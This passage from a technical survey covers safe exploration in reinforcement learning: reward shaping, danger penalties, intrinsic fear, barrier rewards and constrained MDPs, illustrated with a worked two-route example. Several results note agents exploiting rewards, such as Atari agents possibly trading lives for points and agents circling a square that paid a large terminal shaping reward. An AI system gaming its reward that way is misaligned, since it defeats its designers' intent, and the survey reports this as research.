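In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns that the necessity result does not mean all useful shaping must be potential-based. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also preserves the optimal policies in every task, and Ng and colleagues explicitly exempt it. For a designer who does know the task, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies the full set of reward changes that preserve its optimal policies.

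Other researchers have looked for guarantees that suit exploration bonuses, which rarely have potential form. Many of these bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, a practice called intrinsic motivation. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) introduces a method that corrects such a bonus at every step, using the agent's own estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. When an action looks worse than the alternatives on task reward alone, the method lowers its bonus enough to keep its total below theirs. When an action looks best, the method raises its bonus if necessary to keep its total highest. Bahrpeyma reports that this preserved the benefit of exploration bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that demands long exploration, while earlier potential-based corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. The guarantee assumes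 that training ends in a stable policy, and the corrections depend on the agent's estimates, which are least reliable early in training.

### Potentials at the end of an episode

The telescoping argument leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which vanishes if the task goes on forever. But most training uses episodes that end after a finite number of steps, in a state that depends on what the agent did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the leftover term can then change the optimal policy.

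In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two final states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. The shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second, so the agent prefers the second for any γ above about 0.1. Setting only the last shaping reward to zero does not fix this, because differences between the potentials of the states just before the end can have the same effect.

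Treating the potential as 0 in whichever state an episode ends solves this problem. If the potential rose during the episode, the agent has collected positive shaping rewards, and the final drop to 0 cancels them. If the potential fell, the final rise to 0 makes up for the loss. The rule also applies to episodes that end because time has run out. The same state can therefore have a potential of 0 in an episode that ends there and its usual potential in an episode that continues past it.

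In the two-route example, this detail can change which route is best. Suppose the designer gives the hazard a potential of −2 and everything else a potential of 0, and the software leaves the −2 in place when an episode ends in a fall. Then only the fall itself earns a shaping reward, which is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. On the short route, a fall happens with probability 0.1 on the second step, so the expected return drops by 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.8 = 0.162, from 0.81 to 0.648. The long route's expected return is still 0.656, so it is now the better choice.

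This agent is safer only because the shaping is no longer invariant. The designer has in effect added a penalty of 1.8 for falling, and any hazard potential below −1.9 would have reversed the ranking. If a colleague later notices the mistake and applies Grześ's rule to restore invariance, the final shaping reward becomes 0, and an agent trained to convergence takes the short route again, so the falls return.

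Some researchers give up the guarantee to speed up learning. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task in which only the goal earns a reward. With a final potential of 0, all episodes that begin at the same start and miss the goal have the same total return, however close the agent came. The method keeps the final potentials so that near misses can score higher than worse failures. This gives a stronger learning signal but may change the optimal policy. In a task with hazards, the effect on safety depends on the potential of the places where accidents happen. A potential based only on distance would score a fall close to the goal as a near miss.

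### Shaping as a choice of starting values

If potential-based shaping does not change what the agent eventually learns, it must help by changing the learning process. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, in tabular Q-learning, an agent that receives shaping rewards learns in the same way as one that receives none but starts with Q-values that are higher by Φ(s) in every state s.

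The proof compares two learners with the same learning rate α and the same sequence of experiences. One starts with its Q-values at 0 and receives the shaping reward. The other starts with the potentials as its Q-values and receives only the task reward. In the two-route example with the potentials above, both learners take their first step along the short route. The shaped learner corrects its estimate by α times the shaping reward, which is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31. The second learner receives no reward, but it moves from a state it values at 0.5 to one it values at 0.9, so its correction is also α × (0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5) = 0.31α. Wiewiora shows by induction that the two corrections are equal at every later step, so the Q-values of the two learners always differ by exactly the potential.

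To behave alike as well, the learners must choose actions based only on the differences between Q-values in a state, as greedy and epsilon-greedy selection do. The potential adds the same amount to the Q-value of every action in a state, so it does not change these differences. The result extends to Sarsa and related methods, but not automatically to neural networks. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* that it covers only potentials that stay fixed during training.

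Wiewiora recommended that people who use tables set the starting values and leave the rewards unchanged. Starting values strongly affect how long an agent takes to find a goal for the first time. If they are too low, the agent settles on the first tolerable action it finds, and the search time can grow exponentially with the size of the task. High starting values make untried actions look attractive, and in deterministic environments they guarantee that the agent finds the goal in a time that grows only polynomially. Because adding a potential is equivalent to changing the starting values, a badly chosen potential can make learning much slower, even though the optimal policy stays the same.

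### The same policy by a different path

If the task has a single optimal policy, invariant shaping cannot make a fully trained agent safer than the original reward does. A designer who wants a safer optimal policy has to change the objective, for instance by adding a penalty for falling, or restrict the agent in some other way.

During training, however, the potential affects what the agent tries first. Suppose the designer lowers the potential at the halfway point of the short route from 0.9 to 0.2 and leaves the other potentials unchanged. The first step of the short route now earns a shaping reward of −0.32, while the first step of the long route still earns 0.04. An epsilon-greedy agent soon prefers the long route. If it acts at random on 10% of its choices, it takes the short route in only 5% of episodes.

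Those occasional trips slowly correct the agent's low initial estimate of the short route. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent needs about 25 trips along the short route before it values that route above the long one, which takes about 500 episodes. During that time it falls two or three times on average. An agent without shaping would come to prefer the short route almost at once and fall more than 40 times in the same number of episodes. Once the shaped agent prefers the short route, it falls as often as the unshaped one.

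An early test would be misleading. A policy frozen after 300 episodes would almost certainly take the long route and never fall, but after 1,000 episodes it would very probably take the short route. The agent would look safe at 300 episodes because it had not finished learning its task. Deep reinforcement learning often stops well before the policy is optimal, so a potential that steers an agent away from danger may still improve deployed policies. The theorem does not guarantee that improvement, and more training can remove it.

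A potential can just as easily steer the agent towards danger. The original value of 0.9 at the halfway point draws the agent onto the short route from its first episodes, because the first step on that route earns 0.31, compared with 0.04 on the other. Both potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged, but a designer who thought only about distance to the goal would probably choose the dangerous one.

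### When shaping speeds up learning

Ng and colleagues suggested setting each state's potential close to its optimal value, which is the expected return from that state under the best policy. They tested this on a square grid where the agent started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one. Each step gave a reward of −1. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. An agent could expect to make about 0.8 units of progress per step, so they estimated a square's value as minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They tried both this estimate and half of it as the potential. In a harder version, the agent had to collect flags in a fixed order, and the potential rose with each flag. Adamczyk and colleagues say that well-chosen potentials greatly improved training efficiency in these grid tasks.

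Even a perfect potential can fail. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the exact optimal values as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid. Every optimal move then has a shaped reward of 0 and every other move has a negative one, so the agent should recognise a good move as soon as it tries it. When all the Q-values started at −1 or at 1, the agent had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took a long time to become consistent. Shifting the starting values by 0.01 removed that delay.

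When an agent first tries an action, the action's estimated value rises only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ) times the starting value. With γ = 0.95 and a starting value of 1, that threshold is 0.05, so an agent that earns a shaping reward of 0.03 for progress would become less likely to repeat the move. With a starting value of −1, the threshold is −0.05, so a small move in the wrong direction can still raise the estimate.

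Müller and Kudenko fix this by shifting the potential of every non-final state by the same constant. In theory, the shift does not change which policy is best, but it adds a fixed amount b to the reward for every step that does not end the episode. The designer can choose b to cancel out both the starting values and any constant reward per step. For example, if γ is 0.95 and each step gives a reward of −1, lowering the potentials by 20 adds 1 to the reward for each of these steps. On a grid where only the goal gave a reward, agents with the matching shift learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps, and agents with other shifts did not.

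The shift has a side effect at the end of an episode, where the potential must be 0. An agent that moves from a potential of about −20 to 0 receives a shaping reward of about 20, however the episode ends. On the grid with a penalty of 1 per step, Müller and Kudenko found that some agents with the recommended shift learned quickly and others never reached the goal. The failed agents had once run out of time in an ordinary square, received the large reward there, and kept returning to that square.

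The same side effect probably explains a result in Cart Pole, a standard task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 for each step until it fails. The potential was higher the more upright the pole was. Agents with a shift b of 0 or less learned faster and ended up with better policies than agents without shaping, while agents with a positive b scored close to zero throughout. With γ = 0.99, a b of 1 lowers the potentials by 100, so dropping the pole brings an immediate shaping reward of about 100. Keeping the pole up forever would bring an extra 1 per step, also worth 100 after discounting, but an agent learns about a reward it has already received much sooner than about one spread over an unlimited future.

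This matters for safe exploration because accidents often end episodes. A shift that helps an agent reach a goal faster can also reward its first crash, even though in theory the shaping does not change which policy is optimal. Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, did not have this problem because episodes ended only at the goal or at the time limit. Setting b to 1, which cancelled the penalty for each step, gave the best results in that task, and the agent solved it reliably only when b was 0 or 1.

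Potentials that change smoothly can also fail to reward progress. In the two-route example, each step along the long route raises the potential by 0.1, but the shaping reward shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01 as the potential rises, because discounting removes 10% of the next state's potential. At a potential of 0.9, a further rise of 0.1 would earn nothing and a smaller rise would earn a negative reward. Müller and Kudenko show that no continuous potential avoids this completely. They use potentials that grow exponentially, so that every improvement above a certain size earns a positive reward, provided that the designer also chooses the shift correctly.

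It is less clear how much potential-based shaping helps outside small tasks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares it with ordinary shaping rewards on a humanoid robot and finds only a marginal gain in learning speed. However, the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to their scale, which helps designers who would otherwise spend a long time adjusting weights. Knox and colleagues found that all 8 autonomous driving research teams that described their design process to them had tuned their rewards by trial and error until the agent's behaviour was satisfactory.

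### Shaping that changes during training

A designer who does not know the optimal values can use the agent's own estimates instead. Adamczyk and colleagues set the potential of each state to the agent's current estimate of that state's value multiplied by a constant η (eta), so the potential improves as the agent learns. This requires changing one line of existing code. For the tabular version, they proved that learning converges as long as η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The potential then settles at η/(1 + η) times the true optimal value, and the best action in each state is the same as without shaping.

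Adamczyk and colleagues tested the method with a neural network on 40 Atari games, training each agent for 10 million steps. The score improved by more than 10% in 21 games and got worse in 6. Median performance rose from about 45% to about 60% of the human level. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers tried six non-zero values of η in each game and reported the best one, while the unshaped agent had only one setting.

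The theory also does not explain the gains. Adamczyk and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, for which the proof covers positive values of η only up to about 0.005. The best results overall came at about 2, roughly 400 times that limit. Even in a small grid task, learning was fastest at about three times the proven limit. They take this to suggest that the method also converges beyond the range they could prove. The evidence for the method on Atari is therefore experimental, and the scores do not measure harm.

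For potentials that change in general, an extended version of the theorem keeps the optimal policies the same if the agent pairs the potentials correctly. Bahrpeyma writes the shaping reward as

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the potential in force when the agent leaves state s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the one in force when it arrives in s′. The value that the agent receives on arriving in a state is then the value it gives up on leaving, so the sum still telescopes. As with a fixed potential, episodes need a final potential of 0 or some other value that the agent's actions cannot influence.

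A small error in the pairing can break the guarantee. Suppose the agent in the two-route example reaches the halfway point of the short route when that point's potential is 0.9. The designer then raises the potential to 1.4, and the software subtracts 1.4 when the agent leaves. The unmatched 0.5 lowers the short route's return by 0.45, from 0.81 to 0.36 (excluding the shift both routes share at the fork), and the long route becomes the better choice. In another task, the same kind of error could just as well favour the more dangerous route.

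Such errors are easy to make in deep reinforcement learning because many agents store past experiences in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the software recalculates only the arrival potential, the terms no longer cancel and the proof fails. If it recalculates both the arrival and departure potentials with the latest potential function, each update is a valid case of ordinary potential-based shaping, but the agent learns from a series of different shaped rewards. The theorem does not show whether a neural network will learn well under those conditions.

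When the potential depends on the agent's own estimates, the extended theorem guarantees the same optimal policies in a larger process whose state includes those estimates, and Bahrpeyma cautions that this does not imply invariance in the original task. The theorem also does not apply directly to methods that replace the task reward altogether, as learned reward models for language models usually do. Even where invariance holds, it does not guarantee faster learning. Bahrpeyma found only partial theories of when shaping helps. In one of them, Laud and DeJong measure how many decisions separate an action from the next informative reward, and show that shortening this distance can confine learning to a small critical part of the task.

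A simpler approach is to start with any shaping reward and gradually reduce it, so that the agent receives only the original reward by the end of training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes an earlier algorithm that does this, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping. Its inventors proposed it after showing that a previous method for converting arbitrary advice into potential form could change the optimal policy.

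Knox and colleagues suggest a similar schedule for collisions. A car that receives a heavy penalty for every crash from the start may learn to stay parked, because it drives too badly to avoid crashing. They propose setting the true penalty to reflect how much risk people accept, then starting training with a much smaller penalty and raising it to the true level as the car improves. By the end, the true reward defines the optimal policy. But the penalty is weakest while the car drives worst, so the schedule is much better suited to training in a simulator than on a road.

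## Penalties for dangerous states

Potential-based shaping leaves the short route optimal, so a designer who wants the two-route agent to take the long one has to change the objective. Designers usually do this by adding a danger penalty, a negative reward for entering or nearing an unsafe state. This needs no new algorithm, because the agent still maximises a single number. However, the size of the penalty is hard to choose, and the agent has to incur the penalty before it can learn to avoid it.

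### How large the penalty must be

Suppose that a fall in the two-route example gives a reward of −k instead of 0. The long route never leads to the hazard, so it is still worth 0.656. The last step of the short route now has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1k, which makes the whole route worth

0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1k) = 0.81 − 0.09k

This drops below 0.656 when k exceeds 1.71. With a penalty of 1.70, a fully trained agent takes the short route and falls in one episode out of ten, but with a penalty of 1.72 it never falls. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1.70 doesn't make the finished policy any safer, so a designer who tried only values in that range might conclude that penalties don't work.

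If the chance of a fall is p, the penalty must exceed 0.271/p − 1 for the agent to prefer the long route, where 0.271 is the share of the goal reward that this route loses to discounting over its three extra steps. This threshold is about 26 for p = 1% and 270 for p = 0.1%. Rarer accidents therefore need larger penalties, and a designer who doesn't know how likely an accident is cannot calculate the threshold.

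The delay between a mistake and the resulting harm matters too, because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) analyses this for environments where every action has one certain result. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C on every later step. Suppose that an unsafe action always leads to an unsafe state within H steps. After such an action, the agent can collect the highest possible reward, r_max, for at most H steps before the penalties begin. After a safe action it can stay safe forever, collecting at least the lowest reward, r_min, on each step. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that the safe action always has the higher value if

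C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty C must exceed about 0.11 if harm follows within 10 steps, 1.7 if it can take up to 100 steps, and 150 if it can take up to 500.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) observe in *Safe Value Functions* that people commonly add failure penalties as a heuristic, and they work out conditions under which a penalty yields policies that are both optimal for the task and safe. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) start from a list of forbidden actions and study the NP-hard problem of finding the smallest change to the reward function that makes every near-optimal policy avoid those actions while still doing well on the original reward.

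### When the penalty is too large

An enormous penalty seems prudent if the exact threshold is unknown. In the two-route example, it doesn't harm the final policy, because an agent on the long route never incurs the penalty and so gets the same return whether k is 2 or 2,000.

If the safer route also carries some risk, a large enough penalty for falling makes the agent give up the task. Suppose the last step of the long route has a 5% chance of a fall, and the agent may also stay at the fork for a reward of 0. The long route then beats the short one only if the penalty k exceeds about 3.3. If k exceeds 19, staying at the fork beats both routes.

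An untrained agent may also give up a task that it could have learned to do safely, like the parked car that Knox and colleagues describe. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) note that low collision penalties can make an agent reckless, while high ones can discourage it from exploring. In one of their tasks, an agent in a maze receives 10 for reaching a target and −10 for hitting the border or a hole. It also loses 0.01 per step, plus 0.01 times its distance from the target. An agent that stands still at a distance of 1 loses about 2 over an episode of 100 steps. If we ignore the per-step losses on the way to the target, heading there is better than standing still only if the agent succeeds more than 40% of the time. If the collision penalty were 100, it would have to succeed 89% of the time, which an untrained agent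 cannot do. Instead of tuning the penalty, Pham and colleagues learn limits on the agent's actions.

Even an agent that does not give up may learn slowly. Suppose the last step of the long route has only a 0.1% chance of a fall, and the penalty is 100. The step is still worth taking, because its expected reward is about 0.9. But with a learning rate of 0.1, a single fall lowers the agent's estimate for the step from 1 to −9.1. The agent then needs 22 successful attempts to bring the estimate back above 0. If it can stand still instead, it will make those attempts only when its exploration rule happens to pick that step.

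Experiments in SafeLife, a set of test environments built on the Game of Life, suggest that some tasks have no good setting for the penalty. SafeLife agents move through a grid of living cells and are penalized for disrupting patterns unrelated to their task, with the penalty scaled by a coefficient λ. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* gives results for a range of coefficients in three tasks.

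The clearest result comes from a task in which agents remove patterns. When λ was small, its exact value made little difference to performance or side effects. Above about 0.35, performance fell quickly, and side effects soon dropped to near zero because the agents had stopped earning any reward. At intermediate values, both performance and side effects got worse. No value of λ gave a useful compromise, because safety improved only after performance had fallen.

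In the second task, agents had to create new patterns in a crowded grid. They could earn moderately high rewards or cause few side effects, but not both. The combined score weighted task reward by 75 and side effects by 200. Every agent in the sweep scored below zero, which is worse than doing nothing.

In the third task, agents had to find the exit of a level with a green region of fragile patterns and a yellow region whose patterns soon recovered from any disturbance. A careful agent would walk through the yellow region. Larger penalties reduced the damage, but it remained substantial, and no agent reliably learned to avoid the green region.

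In the two-route example, a large enough penalty makes the agent take another route to the goal. The navigation agents also had another route, but they never learned to distinguish it from the damaging one, so they could reduce their penalties only by doing less. The same limitation would also explain the abrupt collapse in pattern removal, although the sweep did not test this. A better learning algorithm might find the careful policy with the same penalty, so these results do not prove that the penalty itself was the problem.

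### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues want to spare the designer from choosing the size of the penalty. Their Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes the optimal policies safe, whatever the task rewards are. By safe, they mean that the policies minimise risk. To motivate the idea, they solved a small chain-walk task with different penalties. If the penalty was too small, the optimal policy ended in the unsafe state more often than necessary, and if it was too large, the agent needed more steps to learn.

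Their formula for a sufficient penalty uses the range of the task rewards and two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps a policy can take to reach an ending, leaving aside policies that may never end. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of ending safely. The penalty is

(R_max − R_min) × D / C

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest task rewards per step. The reasoning behind it is short. One policy can out-earn another by at most R_max − R_min per step for D steps. If the policy that earns more is also more dangerous, its probability of ending in an unsafe state is higher by at least C, so it pays at least C times the penalty more on average. A penalty above the formula's value therefore costs it more than it can gain.

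In the two-route example without discounting, the task rewards lie between 0 and 1, the longest route takes 5 steps, and the routes differ by 0.1 in their chance of a fall. If the agent cannot turn back or wait, the formula gives a penalty of 1 × 5 / 0.1 = 50, which is more than necessary. In the worst case, every step of the short route earns 1 and every step of the long one earns 0. The short route is then worth 1.9 − 0.1k and the long route 0, so any penalty k above 19 is enough. With the example's actual rewards, no penalty is needed, because the long route is worth 1 and the short one 0.9.

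The theorem, as published in 2023, has several weaknesses. It defines controllability, C, as the smallest difference in safety between any two different policies. If two different policies are equally safe, C is zero and the penalty is infinite. This would happen if the example had a second long route that was as safe as the first. The proof still holds if C is defined as the smallest difference in safety between deterministic policies that are not equally safe, because it only needs those comparisons. The definition must exclude randomised policies, because the difference in safety between two of them can be arbitrarily small.

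The 2023 version also called the formula exact, meaning that any smaller penalty would make the optimal policy unsafe regardless of the task rewards. The two-route example contradicts this, because without discounting the safe route is best even with no penalty. The 2024 version corrects the claim. It gives lower and upper bounds on the reward for unsafe states at which the optimal policy becomes safe, and states that estimating this value accurately is NP-hard.

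Discounting is a more serious limitation, because most deep reinforcement learning uses it. For example, an agent might have to choose between two 100-step paths. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately, then nothing, and always ends in an accident. The second gives no reward and ends safely. Here D is 100 and C is 1, so the formula gives a penalty of 100. But with a discount factor γ of 0.9, that penalty arrives 99 steps later and is worth only about 0.003 at the start, so the optimal policy takes the reward and has the accident.

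The theorem also does not cover hazards that an agent can enter and leave, because it assumes that every accident ends the episode. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that the penalty treats all accidents as equally bad, although breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and they suggest giving lesser harms a fraction of the full penalty.

An agent can estimate a penalty from the values it is already learning. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for this with no settings to tune. The agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated and uses the difference between them as the penalty for an unsafe transition. The penalty rises as the agent discovers higher returns, because it then has more to gain from taking risks.

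With discounting, this rule sets too small a penalty in the two-route example. The highest state value is 1, just before the goal on the long route. If all estimates start at 0, the lowest will almost certainly stay close to 0, since even the halfway point of the short route has a value of about 0.8 after the penalty. The penalty therefore settles near 1, below the 1.71 needed to make the long route optimal. A task that gives a negative reward at every step would produce lower values and a larger penalty.

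The experiments are more encouraging than this small case. Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested an earlier version of the algorithm on a grid where the agent starts beside a pool of lava and has to reach a goal. They varied the probability that the agent slips and makes an unintended move from 0 to 0.5. Without slips, the agent learned a fairly small penalty and minimised its failures. As the slip probability increased, it learned a larger penalty and took a longer path further from the lava. The failure rate still rose, which was unavoidable because the agent starts next to the lava.

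They then used a Safety Gym task in which a simulated robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and modified it so that a collision ended the episode. They compared the learned penalty with an ordinary learning algorithm and with two algorithms that try to keep a separate cost within a limit of 0. All three alternatives earned high returns but kept colliding. The agent with the learned penalty had a far lower failure rate and far fewer total failures over training. Its returns were lower, partly because the task rewards movement towards the goal, which detours reduce. The modification favours the learned penalty, because its theory covers accidents that end the episode. In a simpler task with a single pillar, randomly disturbing the agent's actions made little difference to failures or returns.

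### Dangers that a network forgets

Even a well-chosen penalty can stop working after the agent has learned from it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which combine Q-learning with a neural network and usually a replay buffer of recent experience. Once an agent avoids an accident, it stops producing examples of it, and the old examples eventually leave the buffer. Later updates can then raise the Q-values of dangerous actions without anything to correct them. The agent returns to those actions, has the accident again and relearns to avoid it. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the examples that contain the penalty still leave the buffer. A table of Q-values does not have this problem, because an entry changes only when the agent tries that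 action in that state.

A tiny task called Adventure Seeker demonstrates the effect. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each action moves the player 0.01 left or right, with random noise of about the same size. The reward on each step equals the position, and going past either end means falling off. A DQN quickly learned to avoid the edges, but after more training its policy collapsed into always moving right, and the player fell repeatedly.

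Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the fear model, that estimates the probability F(s) of a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps, called the fear radius. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the algorithm puts the states just before it into a danger buffer, and it keeps other states in a safe buffer. It trains the fear model on equal numbers from both. Since catastrophes are rare, the danger buffer can keep every example. The Q-network then learns from the target

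r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where λ, the fear factor, sets the strength of the penalty. The designer only has to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened.

The agent is now penalized before an accident, and also on trips that end safely. Suppose the two-route agent always takes the short route, with a fear radius of one step. The danger buffer contains only the halfway point, which also makes up about half of the safe buffer. Because training draws equally from both buffers, an accurate classifier gives the halfway point a danger score of about 0.7, although the real chance of a fall from there is 0.1. The agent is penalized 0.7λ on every trip, plus λ for each fall, so a fear factor of only about 0.2 makes the long route optimal. The score measures how typical a state is of the danger buffer, so a designer who reads it as a probability of harm will badly overestimate the risk.

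In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, the agents stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart Pole, a radius of 5 was too short. Some agents balanced the pole for millions of steps, but others kept failing because the model predicted danger only in the last 5 moves, when it was too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20 instead. They also tried a simpler method, having the DQN replay catastrophes more often, but it did no better than the ordinary DQN.

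The results on Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe, were mixed. In Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, an ordinary DQN earned no reward in several thousand episodes, while one with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. In Seaquest, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher but died about as often as those without it, perhaps because they had found a way to gain points by sacrificing lives.

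The method's main theoretical guarantee also concerns performance and doesn't limit the number of catastrophes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy visits danger states with probability at most ε, the fear penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε. With ε = 1%, this bound is 0.005 for the Atari setting of λ = 0.5 and 0.4 for λ = 40, which is 40% of the highest possible reward. The guarantee also depends on the best policy staying away from danger. This fails in an example from Lipton and colleagues, a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave. The best shave is right next to the worst accident, so a wide fear radius would make the robot shave badly, and a narrow one might apply the penalty too late to prevent an accident.

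### Barriers as shaping rewards

Where the unsafe region is known in advance, the designer can write the warning signal down instead of learning it. Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, borrow a tool from control theory for this. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. If its rate of change ḣ satisfies

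ḣ + ch ≥ 0

at every moment, for some positive constant c, a system that starts in the safe region never leaves it. The condition allows the system to approach the boundary, but only ever more slowly. Nilaksh and colleagues add the left-hand side to the task reward.

For Cart Pole they use h = δ(φ² − θ²), where θ is the angle of the pole, φ is the largest allowed angle and δ sets the scale. With c = 1, the extra reward is

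δ(φ² − θ² − 2θω)

where ω is the speed at which the angle changes. Take a limit φ of 0.2, a pole at 0.1 and δ = 1. If the pole is tipping outwards at a speed of 0.1, the extra reward is 0.01. If it is swinging back at the same speed, the extra reward is 0.05. A penalty based only on the angle would treat these two situations alike. They also tried an exponential barrier, which stays nearly flat inside the limits and drops steeply outside them, leaving the agent freer to explore in between.

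Nilaksh and colleagues report that agents with barrier rewards converged 1.4 to 2.8 times faster than agents with the ordinary reward. Their actuation effort, the energy the joints use for a given speed, was as low as 50–60% of the ordinary level. For a simulated humanoid, the exponential barrier made learning 1.56 times faster and roughly halved the energy. They also trained policies for a four-legged robot in simulation and ran them on the real machine. The barrier policy controlled the robot's speed better after 2,500 episodes than an ordinary policy did after 5,000. They chose the barrier's scale parameters for the simulated walkers by a grid search, and the speed-up does not account for the extra training runs this search required.

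Faster convergence shortens the period in which an agent acts badly, and gentler movements probably reduce wear. But an agent could learn quickly and use little energy while still exceeding its joint limits in a few situations, and neither figure measures how often that happened. The robot also learned in simulation, so the hardware test provides no evidence about accidents during training.

Adding the condition to the reward also weakens it. Control theory requires the inequality to hold at every moment, whereas a learning agent maximises a sum of rewards. Extra rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −2 add up to more than four zeros, even though the −2 violates the condition and four zeros would satisfy it. Nilaksh and colleagues say that their approach gives no safety guarantee and does not imply safety during training. They contradict this elsewhere in the paper, where they write that their formulation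 "inherently satisfies constraints" and needs no formal verification.

Barrier shaping can change the optimal policy. The ḣ term is close to a potential-based reward, but the ch term rewards the agent for every step inside the limits, so the agent may learn to stay there instead of finishing its task. This does no harm in Cart Pole, because the task is to stay upright.

### Learning about danger without meeting it

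An agent discovers a penalty of any size only by incurring it, as in the wet-mop example. In the two-route example, setting k to 1,000 can make the agent less likely to risk a second fall, but it does not prevent the first. Intrinsic fear has the same limitation, since its danger buffer is empty until the first catastrophe. It prevents repeated crashes, which is useful only if the robot survives the first one.

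One response is to penalize the agent before harm occurs. The barrier reward for the four-legged robot falls as a joint approaches the limit given in the manufacturer's specifications. The agent can therefore learn which movements lead toward danger from small, harmless losses of reward. This works only for hazards whose boundaries someone can describe in advance, and the agent must still learn to respond to the penalty before it crosses the boundary while exploring.

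Another option is to learn a set of safe states from data collected beforehand and then explore within it. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025), the most successful approaches do this. The available demonstrations often limit this method, because an agent cannot learn from them that an area they don't cover is safe.

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, try to teach an agent to avoid danger from only a few examples. They compare their method to the way young animals pick up fears from their parents. Before the agent starts exploring, a network with an external memory stores short sequences of images that lead up to a danger, along with a negative value. As the agent moves, the network compares the agent's last three views with the stored sequences, and the agent receives a penalty that grows with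 the similarity. The method uses sequences because an agent that fears a single image tends to avoid everything that looks like it. For example, a self-driving car has to avoid colliding with other cars while still driving near them.

Sanchez and colleagues tested only one simulated environment, Sidewalk, in which an agent has to walk along a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the street ends the episode without any negative reward. The agent learned to avoid the street and solved the task, using a fear signal that did not require it to step into the street first. This answers the objection for the learner, but somebody still has to supply images of the danger, and Sanchez and colleagues assume that these examples are completely reliable. The designer also has to set a threshold for how similar a scene must be to the examples before it triggers fear. Changing this threshold produced a range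 of behaviours that they liken to anxiety disorders.

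## Safety as a constraint separate from the reward

With a danger penalty, the designer has to decide how much reward to subtract for each fall. With a constraint, the designer sets a limit on falls, and the training algorithm finds the penalty that keeps the agent within it. The limit is easier to choose than the penalty, but the agent may exceed it while the algorithm is still adjusting the penalty.

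### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of the starting states, the reward function, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions c₁, …, cₘ, each with its own limit d₁, …, dₘ. A cost function assigns a number to every transition, just as the reward function does. Its expected total under a policy π is

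J_cᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

A policy is feasible if J_cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every cost i, and the best policy is the feasible one with the highest expected return. With several costs, a designer can limit both collisions and energy use without deciding how much energy a collision is worth.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, notes that the discount factor for costs can differ from the one for rewards. The choice matters in long episodes. With a factor of 0.99, a collision on step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total cost, so the limit hardly restricts late collisions, whereas a factor of 1 counts every collision equally.

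In the two-route example with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode, counted without discounting, the best feasible policy is the coin toss described earlier. If q is the probability of taking the short route, the expected return is 0.656 + 0.154q, so the coin toss, with q = 0.5, earns 0.733. No deterministic policy does as well, because always taking the short route breaks the limit and always taking the long one earns only 0.656.

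Linear programming finds the best policy directly when a task is small and all its probabilities are known, but deep reinforcement learning has to approach the best policy by trial and error.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common approach combines the return and the cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:
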